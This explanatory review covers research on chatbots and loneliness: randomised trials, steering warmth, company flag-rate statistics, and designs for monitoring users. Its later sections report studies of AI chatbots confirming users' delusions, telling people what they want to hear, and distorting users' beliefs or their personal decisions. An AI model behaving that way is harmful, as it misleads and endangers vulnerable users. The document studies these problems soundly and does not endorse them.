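In the largest trial so far, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) reports that 12,365 people took part and that those who talked to chatbots rated the conversations as pleasant.

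Before the trial, the team published a plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), which gave reasons to expect either result. Conversations might help people work through their worries and reconnect with friends, or they might encourage people to brood and replace time with others. The plan also specified the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, as the effect of the assignment itself, whether or not people held the conversations. Researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Comparing only the people who followed the instructions would undo the randomisation, because someone who keeps up a daily task for a month may differ from someone who gives up.

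The result is strong evidence that the instruction had bad effects on average, but less clear evidence about the effects of the chatbot itself, because the treatment group also spent a month putting their feelings and problems into words every day, and the control group had no such task. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Keeping a diary might also have these effects.

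Two smaller trials gave the control group another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. The student trial described by UBC Psychology had 296 participants and compared talking to a chatbot with texting a fellow student and writing in a journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely.

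These two trials do not contradict the French one, because they were too small to detect modest effects. With the usual 5% threshold, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2 / number of people in each group)

standard deviations, or somewhat less if researchers adjust for people's scores at the start. With 92 people in each group, this is 0.41. With the 99 or so in each group of the student trial, it is 0.40. The French team planned for 4,000 in each group, which gives 0.06. A chatbot that raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations would therefore probably produce a significant result in France and none in the smaller trials. The same calculation is a reason for caution about the French results, because in a trial of that size even a difference of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

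### Warmth and attachment

Other trials compare different versions of a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They did this with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. At the highest dose, +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal.

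In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

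People found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points in the twentieth. Over the month, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot, and this sadness rose faster with the friendlier versions. People who had talked to a friendlier version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. These effects were strongest at a dose of +0.5, and at +1 people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3.

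After a month, emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) did not differ detectably between people who used friendlier and colder versions of the chatbot. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, which fits the suspicion that daily talk about one's problems contributed to the French result.

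This does not show that the personal conversations did harm. People who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, and those who discussed politics for a month were slightly better off. But this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure is hard to interpret by itself because they sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and pure noise would have put about a quarter of people in each group.

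Comparing the versions is more informative, because noise should affect them all similarly. For every 23 people assigned to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. This difference does not show which people the friendlier version affected. The friendlier version could have caused the pattern in 4% of people and prevented it in none, or caused it in 10% and prevented it in 6%.

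Personalisation seems to matter less than warmth. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial from September 2026, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and some had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation.

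The trial randomly assigned personalisation but not repetition, since everyone had five sessions. The measured effect of repetition is therefore a change within people over five days, and part of it could come from participants growing used to the questions or to the study itself. A trial could test repetition by randomly assigning some people to one session and others to five.

### Two weeks without AI

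Most trials add chatbot conversations to people's lives, but Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people who already used them. They used a browser extension that blocked 36 services and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message from another device. They asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. Eighty-four percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

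The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

Participants' written comments suggest how giving up a work tool could make people less lonely. About 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned fewer distractions or more free time. In an exploratory analysis, people who were more satisfied with their social lives after one week tended to be less lonely after two. The trial did not randomly assign social satisfaction, so this step of the explanation is a correlation.

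Two weeks after the block ended, loneliness was still lower in the two-week group, by 0.16 standard deviations. People in that group reported using AI less than the comparison group did, which could explain why the effect lasted. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

The main threat to these results is dropout. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the people who had given up AI for the whole period answered the survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the people who stayed may have differed between groups. One check, which the French team also planned to use, is to calculate how much dropout could have biased the result. About 14% of the two-week group's answers came from people who might have dropped out if they had been in the other group. If loneliness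 follows a bell curve and those people were the loneliest in their group, removing them would lower the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. If they were the least lonely, removing them would raise it by the same amount, which is more than twice the estimated effect.

Those are extreme cases, and Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they used weights to correct for dropout.

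The sample also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and stopping might have mattered most for these people.

### How the results can fit together

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a caring chatbot immediately reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. But in the French trial, a month of chatbot conversations made people lonelier. Other trials found no lasting change, and Zhao and colleagues found that people benefited from stopping.

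All of this could be true because the trials estimated different things. Suppose each day's conversation makes someone 1 point less lonely for an hour. It also takes a little time or effort away from their friendships, which adds 0.02 points of loneliness, and 95% of any such increase carries over to the next day. After n days, the accumulated cost is

0.02 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

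points. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers studying this one process would find the following:

| What researchers compare | Difference in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a conversation with just before it | −1 | −0.50 |
| Three weeks of daily use with none | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Four weeks of daily use with none | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Long-term users after two weeks without the chatbot with those who continued | −0.20 | −0.10 |

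The first difference is large and easy to detect. A trial with 92 people in each group would probably miss the second, and its researchers would report no significant effect. The French trial was large enough to detect the third. The fourth happens to match the estimate from Zhao and colleagues. Participants would also be right to say they enjoyed the conversations, since the relief is real and the harm builds up too slowly to notice.

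The numbers are invented, so they show only that the findings are compatible. The trials also tested different things on different people. The relief came from a companion chatbot, while most of the people who gave up AI had been using it for work. The invented process also predicts that the gap would shrink to 0.05 standard deviations two weeks after people resumed normal use, but Zhao and colleagues found 0.16. The larger figure could be due to chance or to people continuing to use AI less.

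### Randomising the same person many times

An ordinary trial assigns each person once. In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers assign the same person again and again, often several times a day. To study a companion app, they could proceed as follows:

1. Each evening for eight weeks, software randomly decides whether to block the app on a participant's phone.
2. The participant reports how lonely they feel at bedtime and the next morning.
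3. Researchers compare each person's blocked evenings with the same person's other evenings, then average the differences.

This within-person comparison can be interpreted causally. Quarrels will be about equally common on blocked and unblocked evenings, so they cannot explain the difference between them. Researchers can also check whether the chatbot helps more on some evenings than on others, for example by asking people how lonely they feel before each evening's random assignment.

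Repeated assignment can also be used to estimate the average effect on one person, which an ordinary trial cannot do. The estimate would be rough, with a standard error of about 0.27 points for each person after 56 evenings if the unexplained part of loneliness has a standard deviation of 1 point. For the estimate to be valid, the effect would also have to stay much the same for eight weeks and fade before the next evening.

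*Promoting Psychological Resilience and Well-Being in Youth* (Wierzba, Schick and colleagues, 2026) used data from trials of this kind, though the app offered breathing and other exercises instead of a chatbot. For each of 170 young people, the software randomly decided up to seven times a day for 30 days (up to 210 times per person) whether an algorithm or chance would choose the next exercise.

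Their paper instead tests whether people felt better at the next prompt after starting an exercise than after not starting one. They did not, and for positive mood the 95% interval was −0.04 to 0.04. But the young people chose whether to start. If they did so mainly when they were stressed, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The same problem affects the minutes of use that Fang and colleagues recorded, because random assignment protects only the comparison that researchers randomised.

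Micro-randomised trials are suited to effects that appear and fade within hours. In the invented process above, blocking the chatbot for one evening would reduce the lasting harm by only 0.02 points. Even with 200 people and 56 evenings each, the standard error would also be about 0.02, so researchers would detect the hour of relief but not the lasting harm.

### Slow and rare harms

The treatments in the chatbot trials described here lasted between five days and four weeks, so the trials could miss much of an effect that builds slowly. In the example of User F, whose loneliness built up over a year of heavy use, each extra hour of daily use eventually added 1 point of loneliness, but only about a quarter of a point would have appeared in the first four weeks.

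Longer trials would help, but few people would agree to give up AI for a year, and many would drop out or use it anyway. A more practical option is to assign treatments briefly and keep measuring afterwards, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks. The panel study in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed people for a year, but without random assignment.

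Taking the chatbot away from long-term users also gives only a partial answer. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that the effect of stopping need not be the reverse of the effect of starting. If long-time users of a language-learning app stopped for a week, they would remain about as fluent as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who has lost touch with friends over several years will not get them back in a fortnight. A withdrawal trial that finds no benefit from stopping is therefore weak evidence that long-term use was harmless.

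Even the French trial was far too small to study rare crises. If 1 user in 10,000 had a breakdown because of a chatbot, researchers would expect fewer than one case among the roughly 6,200 people assigned to the conversations. If they saw none, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 6,200, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would have almost 50,000 cases.

Trials may also exclude the people most at risk. For example, Wierzba and colleagues did not admit anyone with a current mental health diagnosis or acute suicidal thoughts. Researchers can instead measure milder and more common signs, such as distress at parting from a chatbot, but they would need other evidence that these signs lead to crises.

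### Instructed and chosen use

Someone who talks to a chatbot for five minutes at a researcher's request may have little in common with someone who chooses to talk to one late into the night. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about devoted users of companion apps, who might be helped or harmed more than other people.

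Such trials are still relevant, because many people first try a chatbot when a friend, a school or an advertisement suggests it. The French trial is a fair test of advising people to talk to AI about their lives. To study heavy users, researchers can randomly assign them to cut back, or randomise features within an app they already use.

Another solution is to ask everyone what they would choose, then randomly assign some people to a treatment and let the rest have their choice. Researchers could then estimate the effect separately for people who wanted a chatbot and people who did not. If the chatbot helped only those who had wanted one, an ordinary trial would average the two groups and understate the benefit to its likely users.

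### When everyone uses the technology

Trials of individuals can also miss effects that spread between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether heavy demand causes blackouts. If researchers overload a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they overload enough of them, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two groups have the same outcome, so the researchers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

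Something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose people in a town start asking AI for advice instead of phoning each other, and everyone's loneliness score rises by half a point because they get fewer calls, whether or not they use AI. If researchers then persuade a few hundred residents to stop using AI, those residents' friends will still not phone them. The residents who stopped will be as lonely as those who didn't, and the trial will show no effect.

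Bak-Coleman and colleagues were writing about social media, where users constantly see what others post. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, so a trial comparing, say, a colder and a warmer version is less likely to have this problem. The problem is more serious when studying whether AI replaces contact between people. When participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues asked a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT, the colleague gained some company too, and the trial did not count that benefit.

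Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole groups, such as schools or university halls, so that friends give up AI together. This takes many more participants, because people in the same group resemble each other. If 5% of the variance in loneliness lies between schools, a trial with 100 students from each of 40 schools is about as precise as one that randomises 670 unrelated people. Such a trial also can't measure changes that spread across a whole country, which researchers have to study with observational data and simulations.

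Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that even an accurate estimate of what would happen without social media is of little practical use, because no government is likely to abolish it. They recommend studying design choices instead. For chatbots, these could include how warm the model is, whether it remembers past conversations and whether it encourages users to contact their friends.

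## Usage records: what company figures on troubled conversations measure

Companies that run chatbots can observe far more people than any trial can, including people in rare crises. Their staff can't read millions of conversations, so they use *classifiers*, programs that sort items into categories. The classifier here is usually a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the user seems emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The *flag rate* is the share of conversations, or of users, that a classifier marks as showing a problem.

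A flag rate can show roughly how common a kind of conversation is. It is much less useful for showing whether users are getting better or worse, because most companies publish it without following the same people over time.

### OpenAI's study of voice users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If any of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers tested for specific signs, such as the user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name.

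The study compared "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of its users. The classifiers flagged power users' conversations more often. Even among power users, most rarely or never set off a given classifier, while a small number set it off in more than half of their conversations.

These are comparisons between people, and so is the finding that most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in their four-week trial, voice users did not clearly have more emotional conversations. People who want such conversations probably tend to choose voice.

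OpenAI also showed users a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users. Power users answered much like the others, though they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The researchers compared survey answers with classifier flags for only about 400 people, who had completed the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* wrongly reported that they had analysed the conversations of all 4,076. Among the 400, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more flagged conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but the survey mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT, not how lonely they were.

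For part of their study, Phang and colleagues followed the same people over time, tracking about 6,000 power users for up to three months. For each person who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that were flagged. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small group sloped upwards.

Some of those slopes are probably noise. Suppose someone has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of a flag. The fitted line will typically rise or fall by about 26 percentage points between the first day and the last by chance. With ten conversations a day, it will still move by about 8 points.

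The downward slopes may also partly reflect how people entered the study. They joined on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and if such days tend to be emotional, later days will look calmer even if nothing lasting has changed. The 14-day minimum excluded about half of the power users, including any who soon stopped using the chatbot. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases.

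### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the shares of users and messages that showed three kinds of trouble. The newsletter Platformer used a figure of 800 million weekly users to convert the user shares into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
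| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

OpenAI did not report following the same users from week to week, so its figures don't show how many people were affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if 1.2 million different people did each week. A small group in lasting trouble would need different kinds of help from a much larger group who each had one terrible week.

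Rare problems are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users show real signs of suicidal planning in a week. A classifier catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, which is another 6 people. The flag rate is then 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, and two fifths of the flags are wrong. If an update made the classifier wrongly flag 0.16% of unaffected users instead, the published rate would rise to 0.25% even if no user had changed. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones.

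The share of users flagged in a week also depends on how many conversations they have. If a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, it will wrongly flag 0.3% of people who have three conversations a week and 4.9% of people who have fifty, so heavy users will look more troubled even if they are not.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. These figures measure the chatbot's behaviour and do not show how users felt afterwards.

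OpenAI gave no new percentages in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), but said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, growth alone would have raised the number from 1.2 million to 1.35 million.

OpenAI's newest figures, from October 2026, show that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is compatible with a small group of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for 11 minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes. The news reports do not mention any tracking of the same teenagers over time.

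OpenAI also said that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a reminder to take a break (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). The company presents this as a sign that its measures work. But if teenagers would have paused or stopped anyway in 40% of these conversations, the reminder made a difference in fewer than one in ten. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by randomly withholding some reminders.

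### Anthropic's studies of conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. The software classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that people came for emotional or personal reasons such as relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic did not follow users over time or analyse its data by user.

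The share of conversations on a topic can differ from the share of users who have them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports an average of at most 1.15 sampled conversations per user in any category, and concludes that a few power users did not drive the results. But a random sample of conversations includes only some of each person's conversations. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in fifty, and every affective conversation had come from someone who had 15 of them, the sample would still average about 1.15 per user. The figure therefore cannot show how concentrated affective use is.

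Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues later analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things or hand over their moral judgements and personal decisions. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Roughly one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

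The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human's. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would count as within one step, but the published rate of severe cases depends on distinguishing between those two ratings.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they did not track users either. To look for a trend, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps these rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

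Risky topics such as relationships had become more common, but the rate of troubling conversations had also risen within those topics, so a change of topic could not explain the whole trend. A change in who gives feedback might explain it. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 are troubling and 600 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes and the complaints about them, the troubling share rises from 2% to 2.9% (20 in 700), even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility but do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

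### Why a change in the flag rate is not a change in users

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, and 2% of them are vulnerable. In any week, the classifier flags 10% of the vulnerable users and 0.1% of the rest:

flag rate = 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.30%

Then a companion app closes and many of its users move to this chatbot, which doubles the vulnerable share to 4%:

flag rate = 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 0.1% = 0.50%

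The rate has risen by two thirds, although no individual user has changed. About 21,000 vulnerable new users would be enough to cause this increase. A journalist who saw only the two rates might report that the chatbot was making its users worse.

The rate can also fall while users get worse. Suppose instead that half of the original 20,000 vulnerable users deteriorate so badly that they stop using the chatbot. The classifier now flags 1,000 of the 10,000 who remain and 980 of the other 980,000 users, for a total of 1,980 out of 990,000, or 0.20%. The company could truthfully announce that signs of distress had fallen by a third. The rate would have fallen by the same amount if those 10,000 people had stopped using the chatbot because they had recovered.

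### Continuing users, arrivals and departures

A company that can link conversations to accounts can split a change in the flag rate into three parts:

change in flag rate = (change among continuing users) + a × (arrivals' rate − continuing users' later rate) − d × (departed users' rate − continuing users' earlier rate)

Here a is the share of later users who are new, and d is the share of earlier users who have left. In this invented example, a company compares a week in January with a week in June:

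| Group | Users | Flag rate in January | Flag rate in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing users | 800,000 | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Departed users | 200,000 | 0.70% | – |
| Arrivals | 400,000 | – | 0.15% |
| All users that week | 1 million, then 1.2 million | 0.30% | 0.25% |

The overall rate fell by 0.05 percentage points, although the rate among continuing users rose by half, from 0.20% to 0.30%, which contributed +0.10 points. New users were a third of the users in June and had a lower rate than continuing users, so their arrival contributed 1/3 × (0.15 − 0.30) = −0.05 points. Departed users were a fifth of the users in January and had a higher rate than continuing users, so their departure contributed −0.2 × (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.10 points. The total change is therefore 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 points.

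In the example of the closed companion app, the change among continuing users is zero and the whole rise comes from arrivals.

The company has to run the same version of the classifier on both weeks, or a change in the software will look like a change in users. It also has to decide who counts as having left. Someone on holiday in the June week has not really left, so a longer window might work better. A person who opens a new account will look like one user leaving and another arriving.

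None of this requires the company to keep the text of conversations. Phang and colleagues stored only the classifiers' labels and linked them to internal user numbers.

The change among continuing users is their average within-person change. The chatbot may not have caused it, since a recession or a hard winter could produce the same change. It also leaves out what happened to people after they stopped using the chatbot.

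### What the logs miss

A company's usage records cover only its own products. If a company makes its chatbot less affectionate and attached users move to a companion app, the company's flag rate for emotional reliance will fall, even though those users may be as attached to a chatbot as ever. Similarly, romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it. Some Claude users may have a romantic partner on Replika and use Claude only for other tasks.

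A log can show that someone talked to a chatbot for three hours on Saturday, but not whether they would otherwise have seen friends or sat alone. It records a bereavement or a new job only if the user mentions it. Companies can ask users directly, as OpenAI did in its survey of voice users, but the results then depend on who replies.

If someone writes about suicide for a month and then stops, they may have found a therapist, switched to another chatbot or died, and the usage record may not show which. Milder harms can also go unrecorded when people stop writing. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. However, false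 positives could make the measured rates too high.

Users' ratings do not reliably show whether a conversation did harm. People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

A classifier's errors can differ from person to person. It may recognise distress in someone who writes openly about their feelings and miss it in someone who jokes about them. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, so their results may not apply to people who confide in another language. Sharma and colleagues designed one classifier to find users who submitted to Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

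Detection may also depend on how long someone has used the service. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicide and self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced alerts, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, so the tests may not show how well the system detects distress. But if a classifier becomes more sensitive as a user's history grows, that user's flag rate will rise even if their mood stays the same.

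Following the same people does not solve this problem, because users change how much they reveal. Someone who is equally unhappy all year might mention it in one conversation in twenty in January and one in five by December, because they have come to trust the chatbot. Their flag rate would quadruple with no change in how unhappy they are. Sharma and colleagues list greater openness as one possible reason for the rise in signs of vulnerability in their feedback data.

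Anthropic compared the tone of people's first three messages in a conversation with that of their last three, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Conversations involving advice, coaching, counselling or companionship typically ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic notes that part of this change may occur because people describe what is wrong at the start and use more neutral language once they are discussing what to do.

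Even when a conversation really does improve a user's tone, the improvement may not last. Suppose a user's conversations in January begin at −0.2 and end at 0, and by June they begin at −0.6 and end at −0.4. The user's tone still improves by 0.2 in each conversation, but its starting level has fallen by 0.4. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals in its data reassuring, but acknowledges that it cannot claim lasting benefits. A decline like this one would not appear in those data, because it happens between conversations.

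## Monitoring users for harm after release

A company that runs a chatbot could monitor its users to learn whether the product harms people on average, or to notice when a particular user is getting worse. To estimate the average harm, it needs a representative sample and a fair comparison, but it can wait months for the answer and tolerate a lot of noise in each person's data. To notice one person's decline, it needs good data on that person while there is still time to help.

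### A standing panel of users

To estimate average harm, a company could recruit a *standing panel*, a random sample of users who agree to answer a few questions every two weeks and let the company link their answers to their usage records. The questions would cover loneliness, mood, time with other people and recent events such as a breakup or an illness. The company would invite some new users each month so that the panel did not come to consist only of long-term users.

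The sample should include people who use the chatbot only for practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Yet their participants, who mostly used AI for work, became less lonely when they gave it up. A company that surveyed only people who have emotional conversations with the chatbot could miss this kind of harm.

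The company's panel should also include extra people from small groups that may be at higher risk. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that so few people account for most emotional use that its impact may not show up in platform-wide averages. Suppose 2% of users become half a standard deviation lonelier and nobody else changes. The overall average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which is about the standard error in a panel of 10,000. If the company recruited 1,000 people from the affected group, the standard error for that group would be about 0.03, so a rise of 0.5 would be easy to detect. The company could then give these people less weight when calculating the average for all users.

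The closest example is Anthropic's study of Claude users, which also included interviews conducted by AI. The participants were active, paying users, according to 凤凰网, so the results may not apply to people on the free plan. Capability ratings fell slightly, with the largest fall on a statement about building new skills and knowledge. Ratings on that statement fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24, three times as much as in the whole sample, but rose slightly among people over 55. In the interviews, 25% of the youngest group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

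Differences like these are a good reason to run a panel, but measuring them takes many respondents. If 80 of the 624 people who answered twice were aged 18 to 24, and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on their average change would be about 0.22 points.

A panel also has to follow people who stop using the chatbot. When people join, the company could ask for permission to keep sending them questionnaires after they quit. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 panel members keep using the chatbot and are no lonelier after a year, while the other 2,000 quit and are half a point lonelier. A company that surveyed only current users would report no change, even though loneliness rose by an average of 0.1 points among everyone who started.

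Because these people chose to quit, their answers do not show what quitting did to them.

### Randomising who gets a new model first

Companies often release a new model or feature to some users before others. If a company picks the early group at random, the release becomes a trial at little extra cost. For example, half of a panel of 10,000 users could get the new model immediately and the other half eight weeks later. By the formula for trial size, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.06 standard deviations.

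Anthropic reports that in conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) of Opus 4.6. This finding describes the model's replies, not their effect on users. Releasing Opus 4.7 to a random subset of users, then asking users about their relationships, could have shown whether the reduced sycophancy helped them.

The company would have to count everyone it assigned to the new model, including those who then quit. It would also need the questionnaires, because flag rates and users' ratings can mislead even in a randomised comparison. A warmer model, for example, might raise flag rates only because people confide in it more.

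For existing users, a new model often replaces one they were used to, so the measured effect includes the loss of the old one. New users have nothing to lose, and the company should analyse them separately. Each part of the design therefore has its own estimand:

| Part of the design | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires from people who keep using the chatbot | The average change within continuing users |
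| The same questionnaires, with answers from people who quit | The average change in everyone who was using the chatbot at the start |
| Questionnaires linked to usage records | The within-person association between use and loneliness |
| Random release to existing users | The average effect of being moved to the new model instead of keeping the old one |
| Random release to new users | The average effect of starting with the new model instead of the old one |

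Only the last two are causal effects, and both compare one model with another.

Once everyone has the new model, the company can no longer compare its users with users of the old one. To look for harm that takes longer to appear, the company could keep a random 2% of users on the old model for a year. This would be hard to defend if the new model fixed a known danger, in which case everyone should get it at once. For small features such as break reminders, the company could randomly turn the feature on or off for each person each night, as in a micro-randomised trial.

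### Fixed limits and personal baselines

The simplest way for the company to notice that a particular user is in trouble is a fixed limit, such as an alert for anyone who sends more than 50 messages a day. This would flag a hypothetical user M every day, though M has sent about 60 messages a day for two years, mostly about programming. It would never flag user N, who usually sent 5 a day but has been sending 40 since a breakup.

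A fixed limit compares users with each other, while a *personal baseline* compares each user with their own past. A personal baseline would flag N and leave M alone, but it would miss someone who was already sending 200 messages a day in distress when monitoring began, because 200 would look normal for them. A company could also set a high fixed limit to catch such people.

Neither method can tell why someone's use has changed. N could have sent the same number of messages because of a new job.

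### How a control chart works

A *control chart* is a way of noticing that something has drifted from its normal range. Engineers developed it for factories, and psychologists now use it to monitor moods. The version they have studied most is the *exponentially weighted moving average* chart, or EWMA chart. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, describe the standard procedure, which would work as follows for N's messages:

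1. Record a baseline period and calculate the person's average and standard deviation. Suppose N's are 5 messages and 4 messages.
2. Convert each new day into standard deviations from the baseline. A day with 9 messages scores (9 − 5) / 4 = 1.
3. Update a running average, which starts at zero:

   running average today = 0.9 × running average yesterday + 0.1 × today's score

4. Raise an alarm if the running average goes above the limit, which is

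   2.40 × √(0.1 / (2 − 0.1)) = 0.55

The 0.1 is the weight given to the newest day. A small weight makes the chart slow to react to one odd day but good at detecting small changes that last. If N sent 17 messages on a single day, that day would score 3, and the running average would rise to 0.3, which would not trigger an alarm. If N sent 9 messages every day, the running average would pass 0.55 on the eighth day.

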